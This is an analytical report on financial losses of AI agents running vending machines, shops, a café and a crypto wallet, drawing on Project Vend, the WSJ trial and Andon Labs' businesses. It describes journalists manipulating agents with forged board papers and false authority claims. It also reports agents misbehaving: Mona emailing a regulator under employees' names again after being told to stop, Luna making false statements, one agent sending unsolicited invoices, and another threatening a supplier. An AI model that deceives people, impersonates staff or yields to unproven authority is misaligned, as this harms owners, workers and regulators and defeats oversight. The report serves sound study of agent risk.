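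An owner also needs more evidence when an agent faces more attempts. If the agent faces five forged invoices a year, about 300 refusals in a row are enough to show that it meets the 5% standard. If it faces 60 serious attempts a year and gives in to 1% of them, it will suffer almost twelve times as many losses as the standard allows. Showing that an agent meets the standard at that rate of attempts would take some 3,500 independent refusals in a row.

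## Anthropic's office shop and the Wall Street Journal newsroom trial

In March 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs opened an office shop run by an AI agent, which handled real money and served customers who enjoyed talking it into bad deals. Anthropic calls the experiment Project Vend and has published accounts of its two phases. In late 2025, Anthropic also lent a machine to the Wall Street Journal, whose reporters emptied it within three weeks. The sums were tiny, but this is one of the few public records of an agent-run shop's losses when people deliberately try to cause them.

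### The first month and the metal cubes

The first shop was a small refrigerator with baskets on top and an iPad for checkout. Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran it under the name Claudius. Claudius could search the web, keep notes, change prices and talk to Anthropic's staff on Slack, an office messaging service. Andon Labs' employees restocked the shelves for an hourly fee and also played the wholesaler, without telling the agent. The agent's email tool could not reach anyone outside the experiment, so no outside supplier could cheat the shop.

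Andon Labs' founders told the technology podcast Latent Space that they built this version in about three days by replacing the simulated parts of Vending-Bench's code. They expected the agent to study sales and try new snacks, but employees asked it for strange things and it got them. Petersson had hoped it would act like an entrepreneur, who might stock an odd item once five other people had asked for it too. Instead, it behaved like an assistant and treated each request as a task.

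One employee asked for a tungsten cube as a joke, and others then ordered what the agent called "specialty metal items". The agent quoted prices without checking what the metal cost, so it sold some cubes at a loss. Anthropic attributes the steepest fall in the shop's net worth to a large purchase of cubes that the agent then priced below cost.

Anthropic's text gives no dollar figures for the fall in the shop's net worth, but the business magazine Inc. put it at about 23%, from roughly $1,000 to around $770. The chart of net worth covers 13 March to 17 April 2025, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude ran a store and lost money*. Landymore's *Vending Machine Run by Claude More of a Disaster Than Previously Known* cites a New Yorker report that the cube sale cut net worth by 17% in a single day. If the shop was worth between $770 and $1,000 that morning, the cubes cost it about $130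 to $170, or 57% to 74% of the whole fall.

That estimate combines two second-hand figures, and the chart can be read another way. The Decoder describes a decline after the agent bought the cubes, a short recovery, and then a sharp drop as it tried to boost sales. If the sharp drop had other causes, the cubes' share of the loss would be smaller.

The cube sale falls between a steady loss and a tail loss. The agent made one kind of pricing mistake, and many customers took advantage of it at once. The day's losses didn't bankrupt the shop, but six to eight more days like it would have used up the starting money.

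Most of the agent's other mistakes lost less money each. It offered a 25% discount to Anthropic employees, who made up about 99% of its customers. At that discount, a price has to be a third above cost to break even. When an employee pointed this out, the agent announced that it would stop issuing discount codes, but it resumed within days. It sold Coke Zero for $3 next to a staff refrigerator that held the same drink for free. When a customer offered $100 for six cans of the Scottish soft drink Irn-Bru, which cost $15 online, the agent said only that it would keep the request in mind. The $85 profit would have covered more than a third of the month's loss.

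Two other errors cost little here but could be expensive in a larger business. For a time, the agent told customers to pay into an account it had made up on Venmo, a payment app. A shop with $20,000 of monthly sales could lose almost $5,000 if this went on for a week. On 31 March, the agent invented a conversation with an Andon Labs employee who did not exist. When a real employee corrected it, it threatened to find another restocking service, and the next morning it promised to deliver orders in person, wearing a blue blazer. It went back to normal by itself, and Anthropic does not know what caused the episode. An agent with a working email account and the power to end contracts could have fired the only firm that stocked its shelves.

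Anthropic wrote that it would not hire this agent to run an office vending business, though it thought better tools and instructions could fix many of the failures.

### What changed in the second phase

Over the rest of 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs replaced the model with Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later Sonnet 4.5, and added machines in New York and London and a second one in San Francisco. They gave the agent a system for tracking customers and orders, a web browser for comparing suppliers, and an inventory list that always showed what it had paid for each item. It could also send payment links to collect a customer's money before ordering anything. Latent Space reports that Andon Labs split the agent into several parallel copies with some shared memory, because a single copy had to keep switching between ten or more conversations.

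Anthropic reports that these changes "largely eliminated" the weeks with a negative profit margin. The Decoder's *Anthropic's AI store makes money while debating eternal transcendence* describes the chart of weekly results as showing heavy losses in April and May 2025 and a profit every week from October. The losses therefore continued beyond the first month, which Anthropic had written about in June. At least some types of tungsten cube also became profitable after Andon Labs bought a laser etching machine and could engrave them itself.

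An agent can make a profit overall and still make bad decisions. Branded stress balls, the best-selling product, earned a margin of more than 40%, while hats with the shop's name on them lost about 50% each. Anthropic says it isn't sure why the agent sold the hats so cheaply.

From the start of October until Anthropic published its report on 18 December, the business had about eleven profitable weeks. If the three cities count as separate shops, that is about 0.6 shop-years, and by the rule of three, nearly five large losses a year per shop would still be plausible. The invented shop breaks even at two a year. The weekly figures also combine all the locations, so a loss at one machine would not show if the others earned more than that in the same week. The agent still had to ask a person before buying anything, so all eleven weeks were supervised.

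### Why procedures helped more than a chief executive

Anthropic and Andon Labs tried two main remedies for the agent's habit of giving things away. One was a procedure for handling requests for new products. In the first phase, the agent had answered these requests immediately, with a low price and an optimistic delivery date. Its new instructions made it check both with its research tools before replying. Prices rose and waits got longer, but the shop could afford to keep its offers. Anthropic lists this among the changes that helped most.

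The other remedy was a second AI agent, called Seymour Cash, which acted as chief executive. It set sales targets, required its approval for every financial decision, and banned margins under 50%. After it started, the number of discounts fell by about 80% and the number of free items by half.

But refunds tripled and store credits doubled, and these give up the whole price, while a discount gives up only part of it. Suppose a shop gives 100 discounts of $2 and 10 refunds of $10 in a month, which costs it $300. If it cuts the discounts to 20 and triples the refunds to 30, the cost rises to $340. Anthropic doesn't publish the real counts, so the net effect on its shop is unknown. Cash refused more than a hundred requests from Claudius to treat customers leniently, but approved about eight of every nine. Some approvals were surely right, since a customer whose order never arrives is owed a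 refund, but a manager that approves so many requests does little to limit leniency. Anthropic thinks the shop may have become profitable despite having Cash as its chief executive.

Cash ran on the same underlying model as Claudius, had many of the same blind spots, and learned about customers from Claudius. Axel Backlund, who founded Andon Labs with Petersson, told Latent Space that Cash would insist on the margin, Claudius would explain that the customer was in a difficult situation, and Cash would allow an exception. After more of this, he said, the two would agree about everything. Petersson guesses that hours of talking to each other filled both agents' memory with their own messages and brought out the underlying model's tendency to act as a helpful assistant. On some nights they talked about "eternal transcendence" until morning.

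Cash also made plain errors. In one message that Anthropic reprints, it reported revenue of $2,649.20 against a target of $15,000 and gave the gap as $12,287.25, which is $63.55 too low.

A second check protects a shop only if it catches mistakes the first one misses. Here two agents in the same shop failed together, the same kind of correlated failure that threatens a chain of shops. The price check worked differently because it brought in a fact from outside the conversation. A customer's sad story doesn't change the wholesale cost of a tungsten cube, and an agent that has just looked up that cost is less likely to quote half of it. Anthropic's explanation is that procedures act as an institution's memory and keep workers from repeating common mistakes.

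Procedures are limited because someone has to think of them beforehand. This one covered requests for new products. Anthropic describes no similar check for refunds, contracts or hiring, and the agents kept making mistakes in all three.

The evidence that procedures helped is also weaker than a controlled experiment would provide. Anthropic changed the model, tools, instructions and management over the same months, and says there was no clean break between the phases. Nobody ran the shop with the new procedures and the old model, or the reverse. Employees were also tiring of asking for discounts, which would have reduced losses even if the agent hadn't improved. The founders' later experience suggests that the model matters a good deal. In June 2026, Backlund said that a newer Sonnet model rarely quoted prices that were too low, so the shop needed a strict chief executive less. He said Cash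 now handled new projects and Claudius handled daily requests.

### Deals that people stopped

After Anthropic's employees lost interest in discounts, they tried other tricks. Several got far enough that a person had to step in.

**The onion contract.** An engineer asked whether the shop would agree now on the price of a large quantity of onions for January. Cash proposed 400 pounds at $0.65 a pound, or $260, with the two sides settling any difference from the January price in cash. The shop would probably have lost much less than $260, since Cash had found wholesale prices of $0.50 to $0.80 a pound, and at $0.80 the shop would have owed $60. Another employee then pointed out the 1958 ban on onion futures, and Cash cancelled the plan. Anthropic doesn't give the legal penalty, which is the largest part of the possible cost. On 40,000 pounds, about a truckload, the same rise in price would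 have cost $6,000, the invented shop's whole reserve.

An employee reported seeing people take items without paying. The agent first proposed messaging the thieves to demand payment, though it didn't know who they were. Then it tried to hire the employee as its security officer for $10 an hour, well under California's minimum wage. A full-time guard at that rate would cost $400 a week, a lot for protecting a refrigerator of snacks. Anthropic does not estimate the legal cost of underpaying someone. When another employee said that the agent had no authority to hire, it replied that Cash would have had to approve the job anyway. This was a weak safeguard because Cash approved requests so often.

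Some employees tried to buy gold bars below the market price to profit from the difference. Anthropic doesn't say how many bars they asked for or at what price, so the potential loss can't be estimated. Discounted gold is a more serious temptation than discounted tungsten cubes, because a customer has little use for a second cube but can profit from every gold bar, and so has a reason to keep buying until the shop runs out of money.

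Before Cash took over, the agent held a vote on what to call its new boss. Petersson says one man persuaded it that Tim Cook, the head of Apple, had voted on behalf of all Apple's employees, which added 164,000 votes for one name. Another employee claimed, without evidence, to speak for a whole part of Anthropic. Eventually the agent confused choosing a name with choosing a boss and announced that an employee called Mihir was now chief executive. Anthropic says the project's overseers had to take back control, while Petersson remembers that Mihir resigned the next day. The episode lost no money, but the chief executive was about to get the power to approve every discount and refund.

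By the earlier calculation, the owner of the invented shop can tolerate about one near miss a year if one in twenty turns into a $6,000 loss. Anthropic describes at least four in the second phase and says there were many other such stories. The true number may be higher, since Backlund told Latent Space that Andon Labs skims the logs, has models read them occasionally, and probably misses things. Most of these incidents were caused by people trying to cause them, so the count is weak evidence of how often an ordinary shop would need rescuing.

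As the agents got more freedom, there was less time for anyone to step in. By 2026 they could buy from Amazon themselves. Backlund described a case in which Cash instructed Claudius to leave a purchase to it, but Claudius had already started the checkout and completed the order before reading the message.

### The newsroom trial

By late 2025, Anthropic's staff had mostly stopped trying to fool the shop, so the company looked for new testers. It lent a vending machine to Joanna Stern, the Wall Street Journal's technology columnist, and her colleagues, according to WBUR's *Letting an AI bot run a vending machine* (2025). Anthropic says the reporters tested both the first-phase setup, with Claudius alone, and the second-phase setup.

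Wilkins's *Anthropic's Advanced New AI Tries to Run Vending Machine* gives the fullest account of the money. The agent started with $1,000. At first, people approved its orders, and later it could place orders of up to $80 by itself. Early on, it told one journalist that it would not order a PlayStation 5 under any conditions. Then the newspaper opened the Slack channel to about 70 journalists.

Katherine Long, an investigative reporter, exchanged about 140 messages with the agent and persuaded it to run an "Ultra-Capitalist Free-For-All", two hours when everything in the machine was free. Another journalist soon convinced it that charging for goods at any time broke the newspaper's rules, and it cut prices to zero again. The agent also gave up its policy of selling only snacks and ordered bottles of wine, a live fish and the PlayStation it had said it would never buy.

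In the second-phase setup, Seymour Cash, the chief executive agent, stopped the free promotion and announced that it would wait for sales to come in. Long responded with forged documents stating that the board had temporarily suspended Cash's powers and all for-profit vending. Cash argued for a while, then gave in, and Claudius made everything free again. Adding a chief executive meant that Long had to fool two agents instead of one, but both accepted the same kind of unproven claim about authority that had made Mihir chief executive in Anthropic's office.

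The trial ended after three weeks. Wilkins reports that the agent was about $1,000 in debt, and Toohey (2025), in *AI vending machine lost $1,000 to social engineering*, has it more than $1,000 in the red. The OECD incident database entry *AI-Run Vending Machines Suffer Financial Losses and Manipulation in Real-World Trials* (2025) also gives losses of over $1,000, though an AI system wrote its summary. These figures could mean a total loss of a little over $1,000 or one of about $2,000, depending on whether the debt comes on top of the starting money. In either case, the agent had lost its whole reserve, which counts as bankruptcy under the rule in Anthropic's original instructions.

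The $80 limit didn't prevent this. It kept each order to 8% of the $1,000 starting money, but thirteen such orders would spend more than all of it, and the limit did not apply to giving away stock the shop already owned. A PlayStation 5 costs several hundred dollars, so the agent should not have been able to buy one without approval. Wilkins doesn't say who approved purchases above $80. Either a person let the order through or the limit failed to stop it. If a person approved it, the trial had a working safeguard that its testers chose not to use, perhaps because the purchase made a better story.

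Long, who sent 140 messages, is a real example of a customer who keeps trying until something works. Even if each message had only an independent 0.5% chance of working, she would have had about a 50% chance of succeeding at least once. Messages in a conversation build on each other, so the agent's risk probably rises with each one. At the same 0.5% rate, an agent that ended any bargaining after ten messages would have only about a 5% chance of giving in, although a determined customer could start again the next day.

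The second-phase setup became profitable in Anthropic's offices, where most customers had grown tired of tricking it, but lost everything in the newsroom, where people were new to tricking it. This suggests that much of the office shop's improvement depended on its customers' good faith, though the comparison is rough because each place ran the setup once and the newsroom trial lasted only three weeks.

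### Testers, small stakes and rescues

The customers in both places were trying to break the shop, so fraud and giveaways look more frequent than they would be in an ordinary one. Few people would send 140 messages to get a free bag of crisps, and Anthropic's staff understood language models unusually well. But in some ways real thieves would be worse than the testers. They would have more to gain, and they would keep a working trick quiet and use it again, whereas many of the testers worked in a shared Slack channel where a colleague could see the onion deal and object. All the reported tricks came from customers and colleagues, so they included no forged supplier invoices, the danger in most of the earlier calculations.

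Small stakes limit the severity of losses, since a shop with $1,000 can't pay a forged bill for $12,000. They probably also make losses more frequent, because people feel less guilty about bankrupting a snack machine than a larger business. As a share of capital, the losses were large. Anthropic's shop lost 17% in a day on the cubes, and the newsroom shop lost everything. Neither trial tested whether an agent would be more careful with larger sums or make the same errors.

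The agents' results look better than they would have without human rescues. Anthropic says its agents needed a great deal of human support, some of it to get them out of trouble with customers. The shop made its second-phase profits while people confirmed purchases, cancelled illegal deals and removed a false chief executive. Those profits may also be overstated. Anthropic thanks staff in its New York and London offices for keeping the shelves stocked, but doesn't say whether it deducted the cost of their time or of running the models.

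Because these biases skew the results in different directions, neither trial gives owners a usable rate of tail losses. The trials do show that customers could get an agent of late 2025 to give up all its money through conversation and forged documents, without any technical attack. Claude Sonnet 4.5 is well behind today's best models, and Anthropic points out that it added no special defences against manipulation, so the shop was not as robust as Anthropic could have made it.

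After the second phase, Anthropic concluded that the gap between "capable" and "completely robust" remains wide. It expects the hard part to be designing safeguards that are general enough to cover surprises like the onion contract but still let the agent make money. Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team behind the experiment, was more positive, calling the newsroom trial "enormous progress". That is fair if the comparison is with the first month, when the agent lost money even on ordinary sales of tungsten cubes.

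A later test had more mixed results. Before a conference in June 2026, about 25 editors and reporters at Fortune tried to break a newer Andon Labs agent that was buying supplies for the event. Lichtenberg reports that it turned down requests for firearms and marijuana, and the forged hotel letter. That is encouraging after the forged board papers, though a letter asking for forbidden goods may be easier to refuse than one asking a shop to be generous. The agent had more trouble with ordinary work. Handling dozens of requests at once, it lost track of several orders, recorded items as bought when they weren't, and then ordered everything the night before the conference, with the goods arriving just in time.

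## AI-run stores, a café and open-ended business trials in 2026

The newsroom vending machine lost everything because journalists set out to empty it. In April 2026, Andon Labs opened two larger businesses to the public, a shop in San Francisco and a café in Stockholm, each with an agent in charge. Both have lost far more money than the vending machines did, mostly through rent, setup, slow sales and the cost of running the models. The errors that made the news cost much less, though people intervened in several that could have become expensive.

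### Andon Market's accounts

Andon Labs' founders signed a three-year lease at $7,500 a month in San Francisco's Cow Hollow district. They gave the AI agent Luna $100,000, a corporate card and the goal of making a profit, according to Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026). Luna found painters, hired staff and chose the stock, including candles, board games and books. Shortly after the shop opened, Luna predicted that it would make a profit within three months, which the founders thought unlikely, according to KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco*.

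Bloomberg reported a loss of about $13,000 in the first weeks. After five months the account held $61,186, according to the newsletter LobsterBlog's commentary on a TIME report. The German trade site etailment puts both revenue and the AI bill over the same period at about $20,000.

Those figures probably leave out some of the costs. Andon Labs pays Anthropic for the AI, which suggests that this bill comes on top of the $100,000. Whether the $100,000 also had to cover all the rent and wages is less clear. The account fell by about $38,800 while customers paid about $20,000, so if the takings went into the same account, about $58,800 went out. Five months' rent is $37,500, and the two full-time workers Luna hired, according to Fortune (2026), would have earned about $35,000 at an assumed $20 an hour. Rent and wages would then total over $13,000 more than the money that left the account, before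 any spending on stock or painters. Either Andon Labs pays part of these costs separately or the staff worked far less than full time.

The shop lost about $59,000, including the AI bill, if rent came out of the account, and about $96,000 if it didn't. Any wages that Andon Labs paid separately would add to the loss. In either case, the loss was steady. At the average rate so far, the remaining $61,186 would last about eight more months.

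Luna estimated that the shop needed about $500 a day in sales to break even, but it took in about $130. Even the estimate looks low. If the goods cost half their selling price, sales of $500 a day would leave about $7,500 a month, which covers only the rent. Adding wages of $7,000 a month and AI fees of $4,000 would raise the break-even point to about $1,200 a day, roughly nine times actual sales.

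The agent caused some of that gap. Luna priced Richard Rhodes's *The Making of the Atomic Bomb* at $48, against a regular price of $25, and etailment thinks such markups put buyers off. But the founders chose the premises, and they told Observer that they run the shop to test AI systems and are less concerned with retail margins. Without a similar shop run by a person, we can't tell how much of the loss a competent human manager would have avoided.

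### Luna's errors and the people who dealt with them

Luna kept ordering too many candles, according to The Star's *What happens when AI runs a store in San Francisco?* (2026). It also bought 1,000 toilet-seat covers for the bathroom, mistook them for stock and listed them for sale, according to SFist's *AI Store Manager Paying Female Employees Less, Can't Stop Ordering Candles* (2026). Some accounts say the shop had no staff on its opening day, but Moneywise reports that this happened on the second day. Based on the shop's average daily sales, a day without staff lost it about $130 in sales.

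Luna was just as lenient about lateness. One worker was late for 17 of 23 shifts, and by LobsterBlog's count Luna told late employees "no worries" 27 times. In July, an employee warned that they would be half an hour late and then opened the shop 91 minutes late. News Anyway reports that Luna logged this as "no issue". If the shop trades eight hours a day, those 91 minutes cost about $25 in sales.

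Luna's errors in managing staff could have cost much more than its errors in buying stock. According to etailment, Luna didn't reliably follow labour law unless employees watched for problems, and Andon Labs had to step in several times. Luna also paid two women $2 an hour less than a male colleague. It explained that he had more retail experience, which may be a fair reason. If both women worked full time, the difference would be $8,320 a year, more than two months of the shop's revenue, and a successful legal claim could add penalties and lawyers' fees. Such claims are slow, so five months of accounts give little evidence about them.

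Bloomberg reported that Luna also applied for credit. Borrowing allows an agent to lose more than its cash balance. OECD's *AI Store Manager Lies, Surveils Workers, and Makes Erroneous Decisions* (2026) reports that Luna also tried to hire someone in Afghanistan and made false statements about the shop, though an AI system wrote that summary.

The dismissal of the late worker shows how a person can steer a decision that the agent appears to make alone. Luna had written an attendance policy when the shop opened and then lost track of it. Andon Labs told the agent to search its memory for the policy and to consider whether the worker was still a good fit. Luna first recommended a formal warning, according to LobsterBlog, and proposed dismissal only after a manager asked a leading question. Staff at Andon Labs then reviewed the decision and carried it out. (Accounts differ on whether the worker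 had already received a warning. Ynet's *AI agent put in charge of human workers* says that one came before the dismissal.)

Ynet reports that Andon Labs told TIME people intervene only when the agent's decision is illegal or unethical. Here they intervened because Luna wasn't making a decision at all. Andon Labs also has an automatic monitor that compares Luna's behaviour with its instructions and alerts staff when Luna breaks a rule. Such a monitor can catch a forbidden action but may well miss an action the agent forgot to take, especially when the agent wrote the forgotten policy itself. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) gives the memory failure as much prominence as the firing.

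People also handled the largest commitments themselves. The founders signed the lease, Andon Labs employs the workers, and its staff arrange the pay when Luna cancels a shift. The lease commits the tenant to $270,000 over three years, 2.7 times the shop's starting budget. If Luna had signed it for a company with no other money, that contract alone could have bankrupted the company. Instead, Andon Labs bears the risk, and the results include the lease only as a monthly cost.

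### Andon Café's orders and empty shelves

The café's agent, Mona, ran at first on Google's Gemini and had a budget of just over $21,000. AJC (2026) reported in May that the café had made more than $5,700 in sales since opening in mid-April and had less than $5,000 left. It had therefore spent more than $16,000, or nearly $22,000 if the sales revenue went into the same account. Much of that paid for one-time setup. Setup costs aren't tail losses, because anyone opening a café expects them and can decide beforehand how much to spend.

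The mistaken orders were smaller. Willison (2026) relays Andon Labs' account that Mona bought 120 eggs for a café with no stove, then suggested cooking them in the high-speed oven until the staff pointed out that they would probably explode. It also bought 22.5 kg of canned tomatoes for fresh sandwiches. PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* adds 6,000 napkins, 3,000 nitrile gloves and a supply of industrial trash bags, which the baristas put on a shelf called the Hall of Shame. At ordinary wholesale prices, all of this probably cost a few hundred dollars.

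Forgetting is a likely cause of repeat orders. As in Vending-Bench, an agent sees only the recent part of its history, plus any notes it thinks to look up. If Mona orders gloves on Monday and the order has dropped out of that history by the following week, Mona won't see that the café already has gloves and will treat the next mention of them as a reason to buy more. Luna's attendance policy disappeared in much the same way. Most repeat orders could be prevented by requiring the agent to check a list of all orders and deliveries before buying. Anthropic's office shop added a similar list in its second phase. A stock list wouldn't have prevented the egg order, because Mona hadn't checked what equipment the café had.

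The most dangerous thing Mona is known to have done cost no money at the time. It wrote to the alcohol licensing department under the names of Andon Labs employees, reasoning that officials would answer a person faster. Andon Labs told it to stop, but it did the same thing again under another colleague's name. A café that deceives a regulator could lose its licence, and the company could face legal action. The second attempt shows how little protection an instruction gives. If the email system had let Mona send messages only from its own account, it could not have sent them from somebody else's, although it could still have signed them with a false name.

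By November, the café's main problem was a lack of customers. Tuutti (2026) reports in *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit* that it makes fewer than ten sales on most days, and that its AI fees match or exceed its revenue on many days. In its first month or so, the café took in roughly $200 a day, partly from people who came to see a café run by an AI. Ten purchases at $8 each would bring in $80 a day.

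After noticing in the summer that staff were throwing away unsold pastries, Mona also stopped buying fresh food to bring the waste to zero, according to Kenh14's *Giao quán cà phê cho "sếp AI"*. The only food left was a plastic-wrapped chocolate ball that keeps at room temperature. Rubel Ali, a barista, said that office workers and families come in at lunchtime, ask for food and leave. The café had received a newer OpenAI model by then, but the food hadn't come back.

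No spending limit would have caught this mistake, because Mona was spending less. Suppose a café buys twenty pastries a day at $1.50 each, sells twelve at $4 and throws away eight. After paying for all twenty, it makes $18 a day, not counting the coffee people buy with them. Cutting the pastries would eliminate $12 of waste but also the $18 profit, and an owner who looked only at the waste figures would approve the cut.

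### Two trials without a shop

Some operators have given agents money or computing time and left them to find a business. *The Day 30 Report* covers a software company with eleven AI agents and one person who set the direction. In 30 days the agents finished 1,507 tasks and launched seven products. The computing cost $4,999, or about $3.30 a task, and the products earned $207. The operator concluded that finding customers is harder than building things. The whole $4,792 loss built up steadily, and the operator could see it growing every day and could have stopped it at any time.

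In a shorter trial in September 2026, Bottleneck Labs reportedly gave seven models $300 each and 72 hours to make money. None earned anything, and the trial reportedly lost about $3,200 in total. The stakes add up to only $2,100, so the total presumably includes at least $1,100 of other costs, such as model fees. If those figures are right, this too was a steady loss.

One of the agents also reportedly sent $12,431 in invoices that nobody had asked for, about 41 times its stake. Bottleneck Labs is not known to have lost money on them, but they carried the only tail risk in the trial. A $300 spending limit caps what an agent can spend but not what it can bill other people. If a busy accounts department had paid one of the invoices, the money would have looked like revenue, and the agent that did the most harm might have had the best result in the trial. The recipient could then have demanded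 a refund, complained to the police or sued, and the claim would have fallen on the company, however much of the agent's $300 was left. A 5% chance of a $6,000 claim would have an expected cost of $300, the agent's entire stake.

An agent can send hundreds of fake invoices for almost nothing. A person would know that sending them is a crime, and the effort and fear of punishment would deter most people. An agent that treats invoicing as just another way to reach a revenue target has no such restraint unless its training or its operator provides one.

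### Steady and single-event losses compared

In the four trials, the split between steady losses and single errors looks like this (the sums for single errors are estimates, because the reports rarely price them):

| Trial | Money lost | Steady loss and planned costs | Single errors | Dangerous acts that cost little or nothing at the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Andon Market, five months | $59,000 to $96,000, plus any separate wages | Nearly all: rent, AI fees, stock, setup, low sales | Unstaffed day, about $130; surplus candles and seat covers, unpriced | Labour-law breaches, unequal pay, credit application |
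| Andon Café, about a month | More than $16,000 | Nearly all: setup, stock, running costs | Odd bulk orders, perhaps a few hundred dollars | Emails to a regulator under employees' names |
| Software company, 30 days | $4,792 | All: computing | None known | None known |
| Bottleneck Labs, 72 hours | About $3,200 (reported) | Probably all | None known | $12,431 in unsolicited invoices |

The trials lost about $83,000 in total, using the lowest figure for each. If the odd orders at the shop and the café wasted as much as $3,000 between them, single errors would account for less than 4% of that loss.

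This counts against the view that rare large losses are the main thing keeping agents from running shops. The break-even loss rate assumes an operating surplus that tail losses could use up, and none of these businesses had one. Andon Market would have lost money every month even if Luna had never made a severe error. For an owner deciding in 2026 whether to let an agent open a similar shop, the first problem is that the shop probably won't sell enough.

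The shop's results also give some support to the optimists about tail losses. A 2025 agent in the newsroom gave away its whole $1,000 within three weeks. Luna had access to between $61,000 and $100,000 for five months and didn't give it away, and the accounts of the shop don't describe anyone tricking it into a ruinous sale. This fits Petersson's remark that Luna keeps better track of its cash than the earlier agents did.

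Its customers hardly tested it, though. With sales of $130 a day, Luna served few people, and shoppers don't usually try hard to talk a manager into giving away money. A customer who did try would also have had to get past the two workers in the shop. The five months at Andon Market and the seven at the café add up to one shop-year. By the rule of three, that can only rule out rates above three severe losses a year per shop, and the hypothetical shop described earlier could afford only two.

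Human supervision also made the agents look safer than they were. Andon Labs corrected the labour-law problems, steered the dismissal and told Mona to stop posing as its staff. Without these interventions, the owner might have had the same trading losses plus a legal claim. We can't estimate the size of that claim, because the interventions kept us from seeing how the agents would have done alone. A log of each intervention, with an estimate of what would have happened without it, would be more useful to a prospective owner than another month of sales figures.

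A steady loss is also easier to manage than a tail loss of the same size. Andon Market's owner can see from the balance that the money will last about eight more months, and can change the prices, find cheaper premises or close. An owner whose agent had signed the lease and borrowed against the stock might learn of the problem only when the debts fell due. Poor trading caused most of the losses in these trials, but an owner would still want protection from single errors before leaving an agent unsupervised, even if it sold well.

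### Better models and the Pion platform

Andon Labs' founders expect the trading problems to go away. Backlund told Observer that he and Petersson are "quite sure" AI will be able to do a manager's job. Petersson told Business Insider he thinks AI will eventually run whole companies and employ people, according to News Anyway. KTVU reports that the founders were optimistic about future models, even though they doubted Luna's forecast of a quick profit.

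The rising scores in simulated vending businesses support them, and many of the errors in the shop and the café look like errors a more capable model would avoid. A better buyer would check for a stove and look up the regular price of a book. But so far new models have made little visible difference in the real businesses. Luna logged the 91-minute delay as no issue while running on Claude Fable 5, a later model than the Sonnet 4.6 it started with. The pastries didn't return after Mona's upgrade. These are two anecdotes, and each business changed in other ways over the same months, so they are weak evidence against the general trend.

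A more profitable model might also be a worse employer. Petersson welcomes Luna's kindness towards staff but has also pointed to tests in which more ruthless models made more money, etailment reports. An agent that enforced every shift and cut every cost would reduce the steady losses but might cause more disputes with workers and customers.

In September 2026, Andon Labs announced Pion, a platform that lets other people hand a business to its agents. According to the Russian technology site iXBT, the user sets a general direction, and an agent called Andonos divides the work among other agents, which have a terminal, email, telephone, a browser and access to bank accounts. Users can step in at any level but don't have to. Andon Labs had developed the system internally for more than a year and runs its vending machines, shop, café and radio stations on it. The company acknowledges that the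 agents still make mistakes and that the businesses on Pion lose money.

Andon Labs has opened Pion as a preview with a waiting list, and some teams can get grants to test it. By late November, the company was inviting business owners to sign up (유, 2026, *AI로 카페·마켓 굴려본 안돈 랩스, '파이온' 대기자 모집…"사업, AI에 맡겨보실래요?"*).

Pion could shift the risk to people who are less able to absorb it. At Andon Market, Andon Labs holds the lease, employs the staff, pays for the AI and watches the logs. An outside owner may have to do all of this alone, with a reserve that one bad contract could wipe out. The owner would also learn about the business mainly through Andonos. In Anthropic's office shop, the chief executive agent learned about customers from the shop agent and granted most of its requests. A supervising agent that relies on other agents' reports could go wrong in the same way. An owner can reduce that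 danger by reading the bank statement directly.

A platform with many users could collect as many shop-years of data in months as a single shop could in decades. This would work only if Andon Labs counted and published the losses and rescues at every business, including those that closed.

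## Single costly errors by agents in use

Andon Labs' shop and café lost most of their money steadily, and people caught the agents' most dangerous errors before they cost much. Elsewhere, errors have taken effect before anyone could intervene. The best-documented cases involve a cryptocurrency wallet, two company databases, an airline's refund policy and a stockbroker's trading system. Not all of these systems were AI agents, but each took the decisive step without human approval.

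### A $300 gift that emptied a wallet

Nik Pash, who works at OpenAI, kept his personal AI agent away from money and strangers for several weeks. In February 2026 he gave it a Twitter account, access to trading systems, and a wallet with $50,000 in the cryptocurrency SOL. *My lobster lost $450,000 this weekend*, which he wrote as pashpashpash, describes how he named the agent Lobstar Wilde and let it act without restrictions. ForkLog, a cryptocurrency news site, reports that he also told it to turn the money into $1 million. Strangers soon created a token in the agent's name and gave its wallet 5% of the supply, about 52 million tokens.

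The agent got into the habit of buying a few hundred dollars' worth of this token and sending it to people who begged for money in replies to it. One of them asked for 4 SOL, about $320, to treat an uncle's tetanus. The agent bought about $300 worth of the token and then sent him every token in the wallet.

Reports of the loss differ widely. Finance Magnates' *AI Crypto Bot “Accidentally” Drops 52 Million Memecoin, Flooding an X Wallet* and ForkLog value the tokens at about $250,000, OECD's *AI Trading Bot Accidentally Transfers Entire Crypto Holdings Due to Misinterpretation* (2026) at $441,000, and Pash at roughly $450,000. These are paper values, the number of tokens multiplied by a price that was moving quickly. Finance Magnates reports that the recipient got only about $40,000 for the tokens because few people were buying. SolanaFloor also reports a sale at about $40,000 and adds that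 the same tokens were later worth almost $550,000 on paper.

The $40,000 is the better measure of the loss, because the agent would have faced the same shortage of buyers if it had tried to sell. That is 80% of the money Pash had put in, although the lost tokens had cost him almost nothing. Pash said the wallet held over $300,000 at the end of the day, because the mistake set off a burst of trading and the agent earned a fee on every trade in the token. A shop that pays a forged invoice can't expect to recover the money through publicity. Some people suspected the mistake was a publicity stunt, but HODL FM found no public confirmation of this.

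Finance Magnates describes the error as a slip of three decimal places, in which the agent meant to send 52,439 tokens and sent 52,439,000. Pash blames the agent's loss of memory. The agent had crashed that morning because the name of one of its tool calls exceeded the model provider's limit of 200 characters. The provider then rejected every further request in that conversation, so Pash had to start a new one. The agent's software normally prompts it to save important facts before condensing a long conversation, but the crash prevented this. Pash told the agent to catch up by reading its old messages. It relearned its habit of giving tokens to beggars, but not that it already owned 52 million of them. After buying $300 worth, it checked its balance and mistook the whole amount for what it had just bought.

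Pash could inspect the agent's files, and his version explains why the agent sent its entire balance. A decimal error would have matched that balance only by coincidence, but it is still plausible because $300 would have bought between about 35,000 and 63,000 tokens at the reported values. An agent that misread 52,439,000 as 52,439 would have seen roughly the number it expected. The agent may have made both mistakes. The OECD entry, whose text an AI system wrote, says the agent misunderstood the request. That explanation fits worst, because the agent bought about the right amount.

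Nobody can reverse a transfer like this without the recipient's help. A program outside the agent that refused any transfer above $500 would have prevented the loss, and so would a program that compared the number of tokens sent with the number just bought. A budget covering only Pash's $50,000 would not have helped, because the tokens came from strangers.

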